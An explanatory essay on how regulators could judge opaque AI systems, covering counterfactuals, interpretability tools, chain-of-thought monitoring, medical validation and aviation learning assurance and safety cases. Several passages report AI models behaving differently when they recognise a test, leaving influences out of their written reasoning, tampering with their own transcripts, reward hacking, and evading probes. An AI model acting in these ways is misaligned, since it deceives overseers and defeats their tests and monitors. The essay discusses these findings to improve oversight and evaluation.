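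A person refused a loan usually has little use for a list of how much each factor counted in the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a sample explanation for an insurance customer, in which driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. The customer still can't work out from this how much a different car would lower the premium.

Counterfactual explanations are meant to fill this gap. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refused an applicant a loan because her income was £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. They want such an explanation to help the person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. If the applicant actually earns £46,000, she has grounds for a complaint, and otherwise she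 knows what income to aim for.

To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new input x′, y′ is the result the person wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from the person's real data x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It can use the same optimisation software that trained the model. Because there may be many answers, it can run the search from several random starting points.

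The answer depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. One black student had an average of 3.3, a test score of 28 and a predicted result well below the mean. With ordinary squared distance, reaching the mean required raising the average to 5.3 and the test score to 28.9 and changing the race to white, though few American colleges award an average above 4. Dividing each change by how much that input typically varies left the average at 3.3 and raised the test score to 33.5, but still changed the race to white.

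The student cannot act on this explanation but could use it to contest the prediction, because it is evidence that the model's treatment of this student depends on race. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

Counterfactuals do distinguish the two cars. The AND car would not have braked if the radar alone had detected nothing, whereas the OR car would have kept going only if both sensors had detected nothing. Counterfactuals work less well for the landing aid. The smallest change to the image that shifts where the aid places the runway's corner is likely to be a faint pattern that no camera would ever record. Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals for images need more research before anyone can rely on them.

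After-the-fact explanations are linked to a model's outputs but not to the steps inside the model. The definition of a Shapley value ties it to those outputs, and a counterfactual is a testable claim about them. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it argues that such explanations cannot support a challenge because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output. A loan applicant can often do without a link to the model's internal steps, but a certifier who has to predict the landing aid's behaviour at an unfamiliar airfield may not be able to.

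*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares post-hoc explanations to scientific models, which leave things out but are still useful as long as their users know where they depart from the truth. This is a fair defence of an engineer who uses a heat map to decide what to test next, but a weaker one for a regulator who has only the heat map and cannot test the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that even a faithful explanation shows what the model relies on, not whether the world works that way. For example, SHAP could correctly report that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk, but a doctor would still have to recognise that as a reason to distrust the model.

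## The case for examining the network's internal computation

The AND car and the OR car get identical feature attributions, but an engineer who could read their networks would quickly tell them apart. Let c be 1 if the camera reports an obstacle and 0 if it does not, and let r be the same for the radar. The AND car could compute

max(0, c + r − 1)

and the OR car

max(0, c + r) − max(0, c + r − 1)

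In the AND car, the −1 cancels a single report, so one sensor alone cannot make the car brake. In the OR car, a single report gives 1 − 0 = 1, and the second term only keeps the total from reaching 2 when both sensors report. The engineer knows what each car will do if the radar fails or raises a false alarm, without testing either fault.

Supporters of mechanistic interpretability want to read large networks in this way. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of the aim, which compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. On this view, an explanation built from inputs and outputs is only a guess about the mechanism, and someone has to look inside the network to check it. A correct account of the landing aid's mechanism would also hold for landings that nobody has flown.

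A language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can pass the test and misbehave later. Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that reading the model's computation may avoid this problem because it doesn't need the model's cooperation.

### Why a neuron can be hard to read

Daedalean's engineers can already print every weight. To understand the network's computation, they would have to divide it into parts that mean something to a person. The obvious choice is the neuron, which produces one number in a layer's output, called its activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero. If one neuron in the landing network fired only for painted stripes, an engineer could label it and go on to the next.

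Many neurons seemed to have no single label. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a famous neuron in an early image network that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For years their leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts on the same neurons.

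A network with two neurons, whose values may be negative, could store three concepts by giving each a direction 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0) for stripes, (−0.5, 0.87) for tyre marks and (−0.5, −0.87) for grass. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that concept's two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If the picture contains only stripes, the totals are 1 for stripes and −0.5 for each of the other two, which become zero. If it contains stripes and tyre marks, the totals are about 0.5 for each of them and −1 for grass, so the layer detects both concepts at half strength and sets grass to zero.

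The packing works well when the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron is active for all three concepts, so an engineer who studied it alone could not match it to just one. A layer with thousands of neurons can represent far more directions than it has neurons, if the directions can overlap slightly.

### Extracting candidate features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It takes the activations *h* from one layer, at one position in a text, and computes

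f = max(0, Eh + a)

ĥ = Df + c

The list *f* is much longer than *h*. Training adjusts the tables *E* and *D* and the offsets *a* and *c* to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activations. The second penalises activity in *f*, so only a few entries are above zero for any given input. Each entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of *D* is its direction. In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would find three features, one per concept. These features would have no labels, so a researcher or another language model has to write one for each, based on the inputs that activate it most.

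Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses these features in safety work. Its researchers find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, look for the features that were active, and watch for the same features elsewhere. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two practical problems with this method: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern only syntax or particular words. They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before extracting features. A judge model rated the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. But when used to pick the right turn out of ten, the averaged features were correct 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary features.

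The autoencoder's copy also loses information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with the copy, the model's predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A regulator who receives a list of features should therefore ask how well the model performs using only those features, since a fault could lie in whatever the copy leaves out.

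### Tracing one output

A list of features doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. For this, researchers draw an attribution graph, which follows a single output back through the network. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is roughly

a_s × ∂t/∂a_s

where a_s is the activity of s. This is the kind of gradient that produces a saliency map, but it now applies to steps inside the network. The program keeps the strongest links and drops the rest.

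Suppose the landing network has put the start of the runway fifty metres too far along. The graph might show a "painted stripes" feature with an activity of 0.2 and a rate of 1.5, contributing 0.3 to the error, and a "dark band" feature with an activity of 2 and a rate of 0.8, contributing 1.6. An engineer would suspect that tyre marks caused the error, and could switch the dark-band feature off, run the same picture again and see whether the predicted corner moves back. A heat map doesn't allow this test, because hiding part of the picture creates one unlike any the camera would take.

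*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. The neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons in models of this type multiply two numbers, a gate and a signal. The layer then multiplies the product by a fixed list of numbers, *w*, and adds the result to the running activations. This neuron's gate is open only when the product is negative, so the neuron adds a positive multiple of −*w*, which favours "John". An automated description of the neuron, based on when it fires, does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would think that the neuron has two unrelated jobs, although it promotes the same word in both cases.

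This trace covers only a late step. It leaves out how earlier layers turned a question about the Gospel into a state that makes the neuron fire, as well as the other neurons that favour the same answer. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally stand for related concepts. The trace therefore accurately describes only one of many contributions to the model's answer, "John".

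Full attribution graphs also have gaps. They omit any part of the network's computation that the features fail to reproduce. In language models, the usual version also does not explain how the model selected the earlier words it drew on at each step, which may be what the investigator wants to know. The switching-off test can give a false negative, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the part a researcher switches off.

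### Turning activations into text

Labelling features and checking graphs is slow, so researchers have begun training language models to interpret other models' activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. In one demonstration, the model under study was playing Taboo and had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without writing it. The oracle identified both the secret word and the model's goal from the activations.

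An oracle's correct answer may reveal little about the model. Activations carry traces of the surrounding text, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct that text and base its answer on it. Suppose a lender's model reads an application that makes the applicant's race easy to guess. An oracle might name the race correctly even if the model never inferred it, let alone used it.

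Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needs no list of questions with known answers. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser V, turns activations *h* into a passage of English, z. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only that passage and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the pair for a small value of

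‖h − R(z)‖²

averaged over many texts. The idea is that a passage has to contain most of the information in the activations if another network is to rebuild them from it.

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it took its situation to be a test, though it had not written this anywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it.

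Nothing in the training formula requires the passage to be true, which is the main objection Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. If the verbaliser always wrote "wet grass" for activations that stand for tyre marks, and the reconstructor learned the pairing, the pair would still get a perfect score. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that, in practice, explanations make false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that does not fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details become more common during standard training, even as the explanations become more useful for predicting what the model will do. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the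 tool could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but long training made some results worse.

Researchers are working on ways to check the output. Chen proposes a different training signal that curbs the growth of invented claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits explanations one claim at a time, but does not test whether a claim describes what the model goes on to do with the activations. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write example texts that should produce a given pattern of activations. Anyone with the original model can run it on such a text and measure how closely the activations match the given pattern. This makes Feng's tool easier to trust, but a person still has to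 work out what the examples have in common.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool. It measures how the model's output responds to small changes in a layer's activations, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to list the concepts that the layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it in *Circuits Updates* by discarding noisy cases and filtering out spurious words. Because the lens produces only words, its output can't contain a made-up story, but it also can't show how the concepts relate to each other.

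### Retreats at DeepMind and optimism at Goodfire

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activations into a readable form and so make most other problems easier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's disappointment. The team measured progress by how closely the autoencoder reproduced the activations, but did not know how a given error affected the tool's usefulness.

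The team learned more from practical tests, including one that used probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. The team predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Researchers also got poor results when they used the features to remove knowledge from a model. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority, though it still rates them highly for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

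In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to "pragmatic interpretability". They now choose a practical safety problem, try the simplest method first and judge success by a measurable task. They argue that a near-complete account of a network still looks far out of reach, partly because models now carry out long, multi-step tasks using outside tools. They do not rule out that more time and money could produce one.

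Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Henry reports that the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but its output described the scenario as a suspected test in more than 80 of them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations for sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They used the differences as directions for steering the activations away from test awareness while the model ran. Its output then mentioned tests less often, and the rate of harmful actions rose to as much as 8 or 9 per cent, though it stayed between 0 and 5 per cent with most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

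This is good evidence that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, and that the score of zero was misleading. It doesn't establish why recognising the test had this effect. Nanda and colleagues say that the model deliberately chose the ethical action to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The experiment is consistent with both explanations, so an intervention inside the network can identify a cause of the model's behaviour without settling why it had that effect.

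The case also supports DeepMind's preference for simple tools, since autoencoder features did no better than a direction derived from one pair of prompts. Some researchers think the team has drawn the wrong lesson. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, one asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its practical use within ten years. That is a fair argument for funding basic research, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide on an application now. In an interview on the race to read AI minds, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough for "robust guarantees".

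Cammarata reached nearly the opposite view in October 2026. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and helped find the circuit that became the standard example of superposition. The circuit seemed to show an image network storing a car feature among unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the network was generalising in the ordinary way. He blames flaws in the network's design for its unreadable last layer. When he changed the design but kept the size and training data the same, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons. In smaller versions that he trained, each neuron covered a broader concept, such as cars of all kinds, rather than a mix of unrelated ones.

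He thinks that most of the remaining neurons that apparently have several functions acquired them gradually. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons, counting positive and negative firing separately, have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

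In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model was 95 per cent accurate at telling random text from passages that made the neuron fire. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which recovered 73 per cent of the performance that such a replacement could restore. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

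Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, similarly found that in their samples a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. So researchers probably gave up on neurons too early.

The case is weaker for a safety regulator. Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. In a network with a million neurons, 2 to 4 per cent would be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons that nobody understands. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with a given neuron. Bushnaq's estimate also suggests that a small rise in prediction error can hide a large loss of ability. Testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and wants to see results for gibberish, attempts to trick the model, and patterns the model first encounters in the prompt. These cases matter most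 to a certifier, who worries more about the one airfield with worn markings than the hundred with fresh ones. Henry cites a 2021 study in which a neuron in an older language model seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different set of texts.

Anthropic nevertheless moved in DeepMind's direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the company's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has shifted its priorities towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text is proving workable. The company also needs help now to investigate past misbehaviour by its models and to catch new cases as they happen. Anthropic already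 monitors its deployed models using tools that read activations, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Another of Lindsey's reasons is that the company may soon learn less from what its models write.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is its real reason

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a regulator reasons in ordinary language without any of the tools above. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers monitor the chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour. They add that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, and that the ability to monitor may be fragile because it depends on how developers build and train their models.

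Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by adding a known influence to the prompt. In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark about what a professor believed. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. In another 2025 experiment, without hints, researchers asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then asked the reverse in a separate conversation. Models sometimes answered yes both times, with a plausible argument for each.

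METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied that a model can use a simple hint without any reasoning, so leaving the hint out of its chain of thought is little evidence about harder tasks. When a clue took several steps to use, the models METR tested nearly always wrote the steps down. If METR is right, a chain of thought is better evidence about a complicated plan, such as breaking into a computer system, than about a simple bias. A lender's model can mark down an applicant because of race without any intermediate steps, so its chain of thought may not reveal the influence a financial regulator would most want to find.

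METR's defence depends on models needing to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and newer models need to do this less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may also learn to alter what they write. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

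Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) compares the two sources of evidence. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut the developer did not intend, such as copying a solution from memory when the task is to work it out. Goodfire found it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, across three open models and three standard sets of tasks. The researchers wrote simple code examples of cheating and of honest work, then averaged the activations for each. The difference between the averages gives a direction *v*. A probe computes v·h for new activations *h* and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The internet text that activated this direction most strongly included passages about manufacturers designing computers to do well in speed tests and about a program that cheated by hiding information.

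The probes caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed. They detect that something related to cheating is active, but they don't explain what the model is doing or why. They may also fail against a model that has learned to evade them. Henry, who builds probes himself, cites an experiment in which researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. The researchers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, both of which a developer has.

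Šekrst and Geld see the same weakness in chains of thought and natural language autoencoders. In both, training produces text to accompany a process, and people then treat the text as a report on that process. Using text about the model's activations instead of the model's own text does not by itself make a stated reason true.

### Evidence a regulator could accept now

The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many ways of monitoring AI systems are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A regulator could still accept evidence from inside a network for narrow, tested claims. Suppose Daedalean says that its network finds the runway by its long edges and not by tyre marks. The company could identify the neurons or features for each, switch them off in turn, and report how far the predicted runway corners move. It should repeat the test with random changes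 of the same size, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and on pictures the regulator chooses, including runways with worn paint. The landing aid suits this test better than a chatbot does, because it is much smaller and Cammarata's most complete results are for image networks.

Text from an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder should count as a lead until such a test confirms it. A probe could count as an extra alarm. Nanda, whom Henry quotes, defends interpretability as one layer of protection, worth having if it tends to fail in different cases from the other layers. The regulator would want to know how many known cases the probe missed, how often it raised a false alarm, and whether the developer had trained the model in a way that could teach it to avoid detection.

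Current tools can miss problems, so finding nothing wrong inside a system does not justify approving it. Researchers have not labelled every part of the network, the labels may be wrong on unusual inputs, and an autoencoder discards some of the information the model uses. All of these methods also require access to the model's activations, and most of the tests require changing them. The regulator must therefore either have the right to run the tests itself or rely on a developer with an interest in the result.

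## The case for judging behaviour instead of reasons

A regulator can measure a network's behaviour without knowing how the network works. Some researchers think these measurements should decide whether a system goes into use, even if nobody can explain its outputs. The best-known argument for this comes from medicine, where the philosopher Alex John London made it in 2019. The medical AI researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took a similar position in 2021. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View and argues against it.

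### Treatments that nobody can explain

London's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Doctors know little about the causes of many diseases, so a good theory of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does.
2. Medicine therefore accepts treatments that nobody can explain, once trials show that they help patients.
3. Researchers can test a black-box model on patients too, and measure how accurate it is.
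4. Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it means missing some diseases and ordering some needless tests.
5. So regulators should ask for proof that a model does its job, and should not make explanation a general requirement.

Medical history supports the first two premises. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood.

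Testing models like drugs would require developers to show more than accurate predictions. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those reaching the last stage of trials fail. Many of these drugs looked promising earlier, just as a model can look promising when it scores well on old hospital records. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, lists accurate prediction and benefit to patients as different properties, and warns against treating evidence of one as evidence of the other. London accepts this and wants trials that compare how patients fare with a model and under current practice.

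A model's results may also generalise less well than a drug's. A drug that works in one city will probably work in another, because human bodies are much alike, but a model can lose accuracy when a hospital buys a different scanner. An approval based on performance therefore has to state the conditions under which the developer measured that performance.

London argues that the asthma rule, the finding that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, was correct about who dies under the care that hospitals normally give. The records could answer that question, but it would be a mistake to use the rule to decide who needs that care. London adds that readable models can encourage such errors, because people mistake associations for causes. A regulator should instead work out which decisions the data can support and approve the model only for those.

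This argument locates the error correctly, but it depends on someone spotting the problem in advance, as the pneumonia researchers did by reading the rule. A trial might have exposed the error only after hospitals had sent asthmatics home.

Holm's objection concerns what doctors owe their patients. In his example, an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy. The doctor can tell the patient that the system is usually right, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives, so they cannot weigh the recommendation against what matters to her. Holm allows that validation may be enough for medical decisions that don't call for this kind of discussion. The landing aid looks like an easier case, since locating a runway doesn't require discussion with passengers.

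The argument changes when it moves from medicine to aviation. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand the causes well enough to justify a design from theory. The landing aid is closer to a bridge than to a drug in this respect, because the geometry of how a runway appears in a camera image is well understood. Developers therefore have to justify an opaque landing aid on the grounds that hand-written rules perform worse, as Airbus found, rather than that the subject is poorly understood. But performance is easier to check in aviation, because surveyors can establish exactly where a runway's corners are, whereas a hospital may never learn whether a diagnosis was correct.

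### Pilots whose brains nobody can inspect

Regulators already license people based on their performance. An examiner watches a trainee pilot fly and asks some questions, but doesn't inspect the trainee's brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, similarly think people demand less explanation from judges, recruiters and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

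Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the reasoning to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want the systems to be more transparent. Hill disputes the second, which does look weak, because if judges explain their sentences badly, perhaps they should explain more. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

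For a safety regulator, the more important question is how much a test reveals. An examiner who sees a trainee land well at six airfields can conclude that she can land at thousands of others because he knows a good deal about people. She has the same concept of a runway as he does, so if she can find one with fresh stripes, she can find one with worn stripes. If she does something odd, he can ask her why. Her answer may be partly invented, but he can follow it up with another question or another landing. Pilots also tend to fail in familiar ways, such as getting tired or fixating on a single instrument, and airlines have procedures for these.

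An examiner has no such background knowledge about the landing network, which may depend on the stripes. Six good landings are therefore much weaker evidence about the network than about the trainee, so holding both to the same standard would mean testing the network far more.

Engineers can run the network on a million stored pictures, replay the exact frame that caused an error, and install a correction in every aircraft. London similarly argues that a program's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than a doctor's. The comparison with pilots gives regulators a reason to accept performance as evidence, but not to accept as little of it as they do from a pilot. Deciding how much evidence would be enough is a hard statistical problem.

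### Learning assurance for the landing aid

Supporters of this view want several kinds of evidence. London wants developers to list the tasks for which they have validated a model, as a drug's label lists its uses. Developers should also test the model on data from several places, look for conditions in which it fails, and keep auditing it after approval. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Holm quotes, want validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible".

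Learning assurance turns similar demands into an engineering process. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*, the framework came out of a joint study by EASA and Daedalean. The company behind the landing aid therefore helped design the process for judging it.

Conventional aircraft software follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests at each level. Learning assurance follows a W because it has two low points. At the first, engineers train the model on a development computer and then verify it. At the second, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and then verify it again.

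Engineers start by writing down what the component must do and setting a range for each condition in its operational design domain. The range for one condition can depend on another. On a typical three-degree glide path, an aircraft 3 kilometres from touchdown should be about 157 metres up, so the relevant heights change with distance. EASA also allows a few ranges to be wider than the aircraft will need, if training on the extra data improves the model.

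The engineers then set requirements for the data, covering where each picture came from, how accurately people marked the corners, and how to prevent corruption in storage. If Daedalean paid another firm to mark the corners, it would have to specify the accuracy that firm must achieve. EASA also lists likely causes of error, including collecting all the data from one source and using a different camera in development from the one on the aircraft.

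Engineers can check that the pictures in the dataset cover the approved conditions by dividing those conditions into boxes. Six bands each for distance, height, sideways offset, time of day and brightness give 6⁵ = 7,776 boxes. Engineers count the pictures in each possible combination and collect more where there are too few. They also check whether the pictures occur in realistic proportions, for instance by comparing the spread of brightness in the dataset with the spread expected in service.

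EASA concedes that these checks usually need extensive expert judgement, and that nobody can list every background in an image. Worn paint will have its own set of boxes only if an engineer thinks of it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a more systematic way to define the conditions. When applied to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, this method produced a more detailed description than earlier attempts. That should help testers, but a longer list of conditions can still omit an important one.

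The engineers divide the pictures into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the model during development, and the test set to judge the result. The sets have to be independent. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart on the same approach are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a good score may only show that the network has memorised the approach. Keeping all the pictures from each airfield in the same set avoids this.

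**Training and verification.** The engineers record how they trained the model and then run it on the test set. They measure how far the predicted corners are from the true ones, and repeat the measurement with glare, blur and other disturbances. They also try to show that the model will do well on pictures it has not seen, which they can express as a bound of this form:

with probability at least 1 − δ, error on new pictures ≤ error on known pictures + ε

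Here δ is the chance that the bound is wrong, and ε is the extra error it allows for. Such a bound normally assumes that new pictures come from the same mix of conditions as the known ones. How reliable that assumption is depends on how well the earlier work on the data was done.

A model can change when it moves from a development machine to an aircraft's smaller computer. Development machines usually store numbers with high precision, while an aircraft's processor may use less to save time and power. If the processor stored a corner's horizontal position in 8 bits, it could represent only 256 values across a picture 512 pixels wide. The positions would be two pixels apart, so rounding alone could move a corner by one pixel. That is a noticeable error when the requirement is accuracy within a few pixels, and rounding inside the network could add to it. The engineers therefore run the test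 set again on the converted model before they check the whole component against its original requirements.

Most of this is still guidance or a proposal. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to individual parts of the industry. In June 2026 the agency published a draft that extends its guidance to other techniques, such as learning by trial and error, and to operations with no person present. It took comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

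### Building a safety case

Learning assurance produces many documents, and a safety case shows a regulator how they fit together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, report that the first standards covering both AI and safety, including UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, require a safety case.

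For the landing aid, the main claim might be that the system is acceptably safe for guiding a pilot to a hard-surface runway in daylight and clear weather. A safety case could divide it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence before approval | Warning sign in service |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures cover the approved conditions | Counts for each combination of conditions, checked by outside experts | Flights often meet combinations with few pictures |
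| The network finds the corners accurately in those conditions | Errors on the test set and in flight trials | Flight recordings show corners far from their surveyed positions |
| The aircraft's computer reproduces the tested results | The same pictures run on both machines | A stored test picture gives a different answer |
| The system withdraws its output outside those conditions | Trials with fog, darkness and a dirty lens | The display marks a bad output as valid |
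| The pilot notices a wrong output in time | Simulator sessions with deliberate errors | Pilots abandon approaches late |

The argument linking these claims deserves as much scrutiny as the evidence for each. Suppose the network gives a wrong output marked as valid on 1 approach in 10,000, and pilots in simulator sessions miss 1 such error in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one missed error in a million approaches, which is correct only if pilots do no worse on the approaches where the network fails than in the simulator. If the network's errors all come from low sun, which also dazzles pilots, and pilots then miss 1 in 5, the rate is one in 50,000, or 20 times higher. A reviewer could find this flaw without any knowledge of the network's weights.

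Locherer and colleagues call the warning signs in the table safety performance indicators. Unlike an ordinary performance measure, such as the share of people a detector finds, a safety performance indicator shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In their example, if a detector misses a person in more than five successive frames, the claim no longer holds and the engineers must look for the cause. Used well, these indicators can reveal a mistaken safety case before anyone is hurt.

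Safety cases fit some learned systems better than others. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that traditional safety cases rely on a clear specification and a design that stays fixed after approval. The landing aid comes close to meeting both conditions because it has one narrow job and frozen weights. A service built on another company's language model may not, because the supplier can update the model without notice, and the safety case would then describe a system no longer in use. Even for industrial machinery, Locherer and colleagues find no concrete, systematic method that certification bodies accept for AI components, although these bodies accept such methods for ordinary software.

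### Where explanation is still needed

Measuring performance can reveal a fault without showing how to fix it. Suppose the landing aid misplaces the runway in 40 of 10,000 test pictures, and all 40 come from three airfields. The developers could add pictures of those airfields and retrain until the errors disappear. But if the network was following tyre marks, it may make the same mistake at a fourth airfield. A heat map, or an experiment that switches off parts of the network, could show the developers that it was following the marks. They could then collect pictures with many patterns of marks and test the network again, which would also check the explanation.

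Supporters of the Validation View generally accept this. Holm reports that they value after-the-fact explanations for developing fair and reliable systems but object to using them to justify a particular output to a doctor. Explanations can also improve testing. An engineer who learns that the network relies on painted stripes will vary the condition of the paint in tests.

Regulators could require an explanation shown to a doctor or pilot to pass the same kind of test as the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI. The 2026 editorial on healthcare recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. If the explanations help, a regulator who cares only about results has a good reason to require them.

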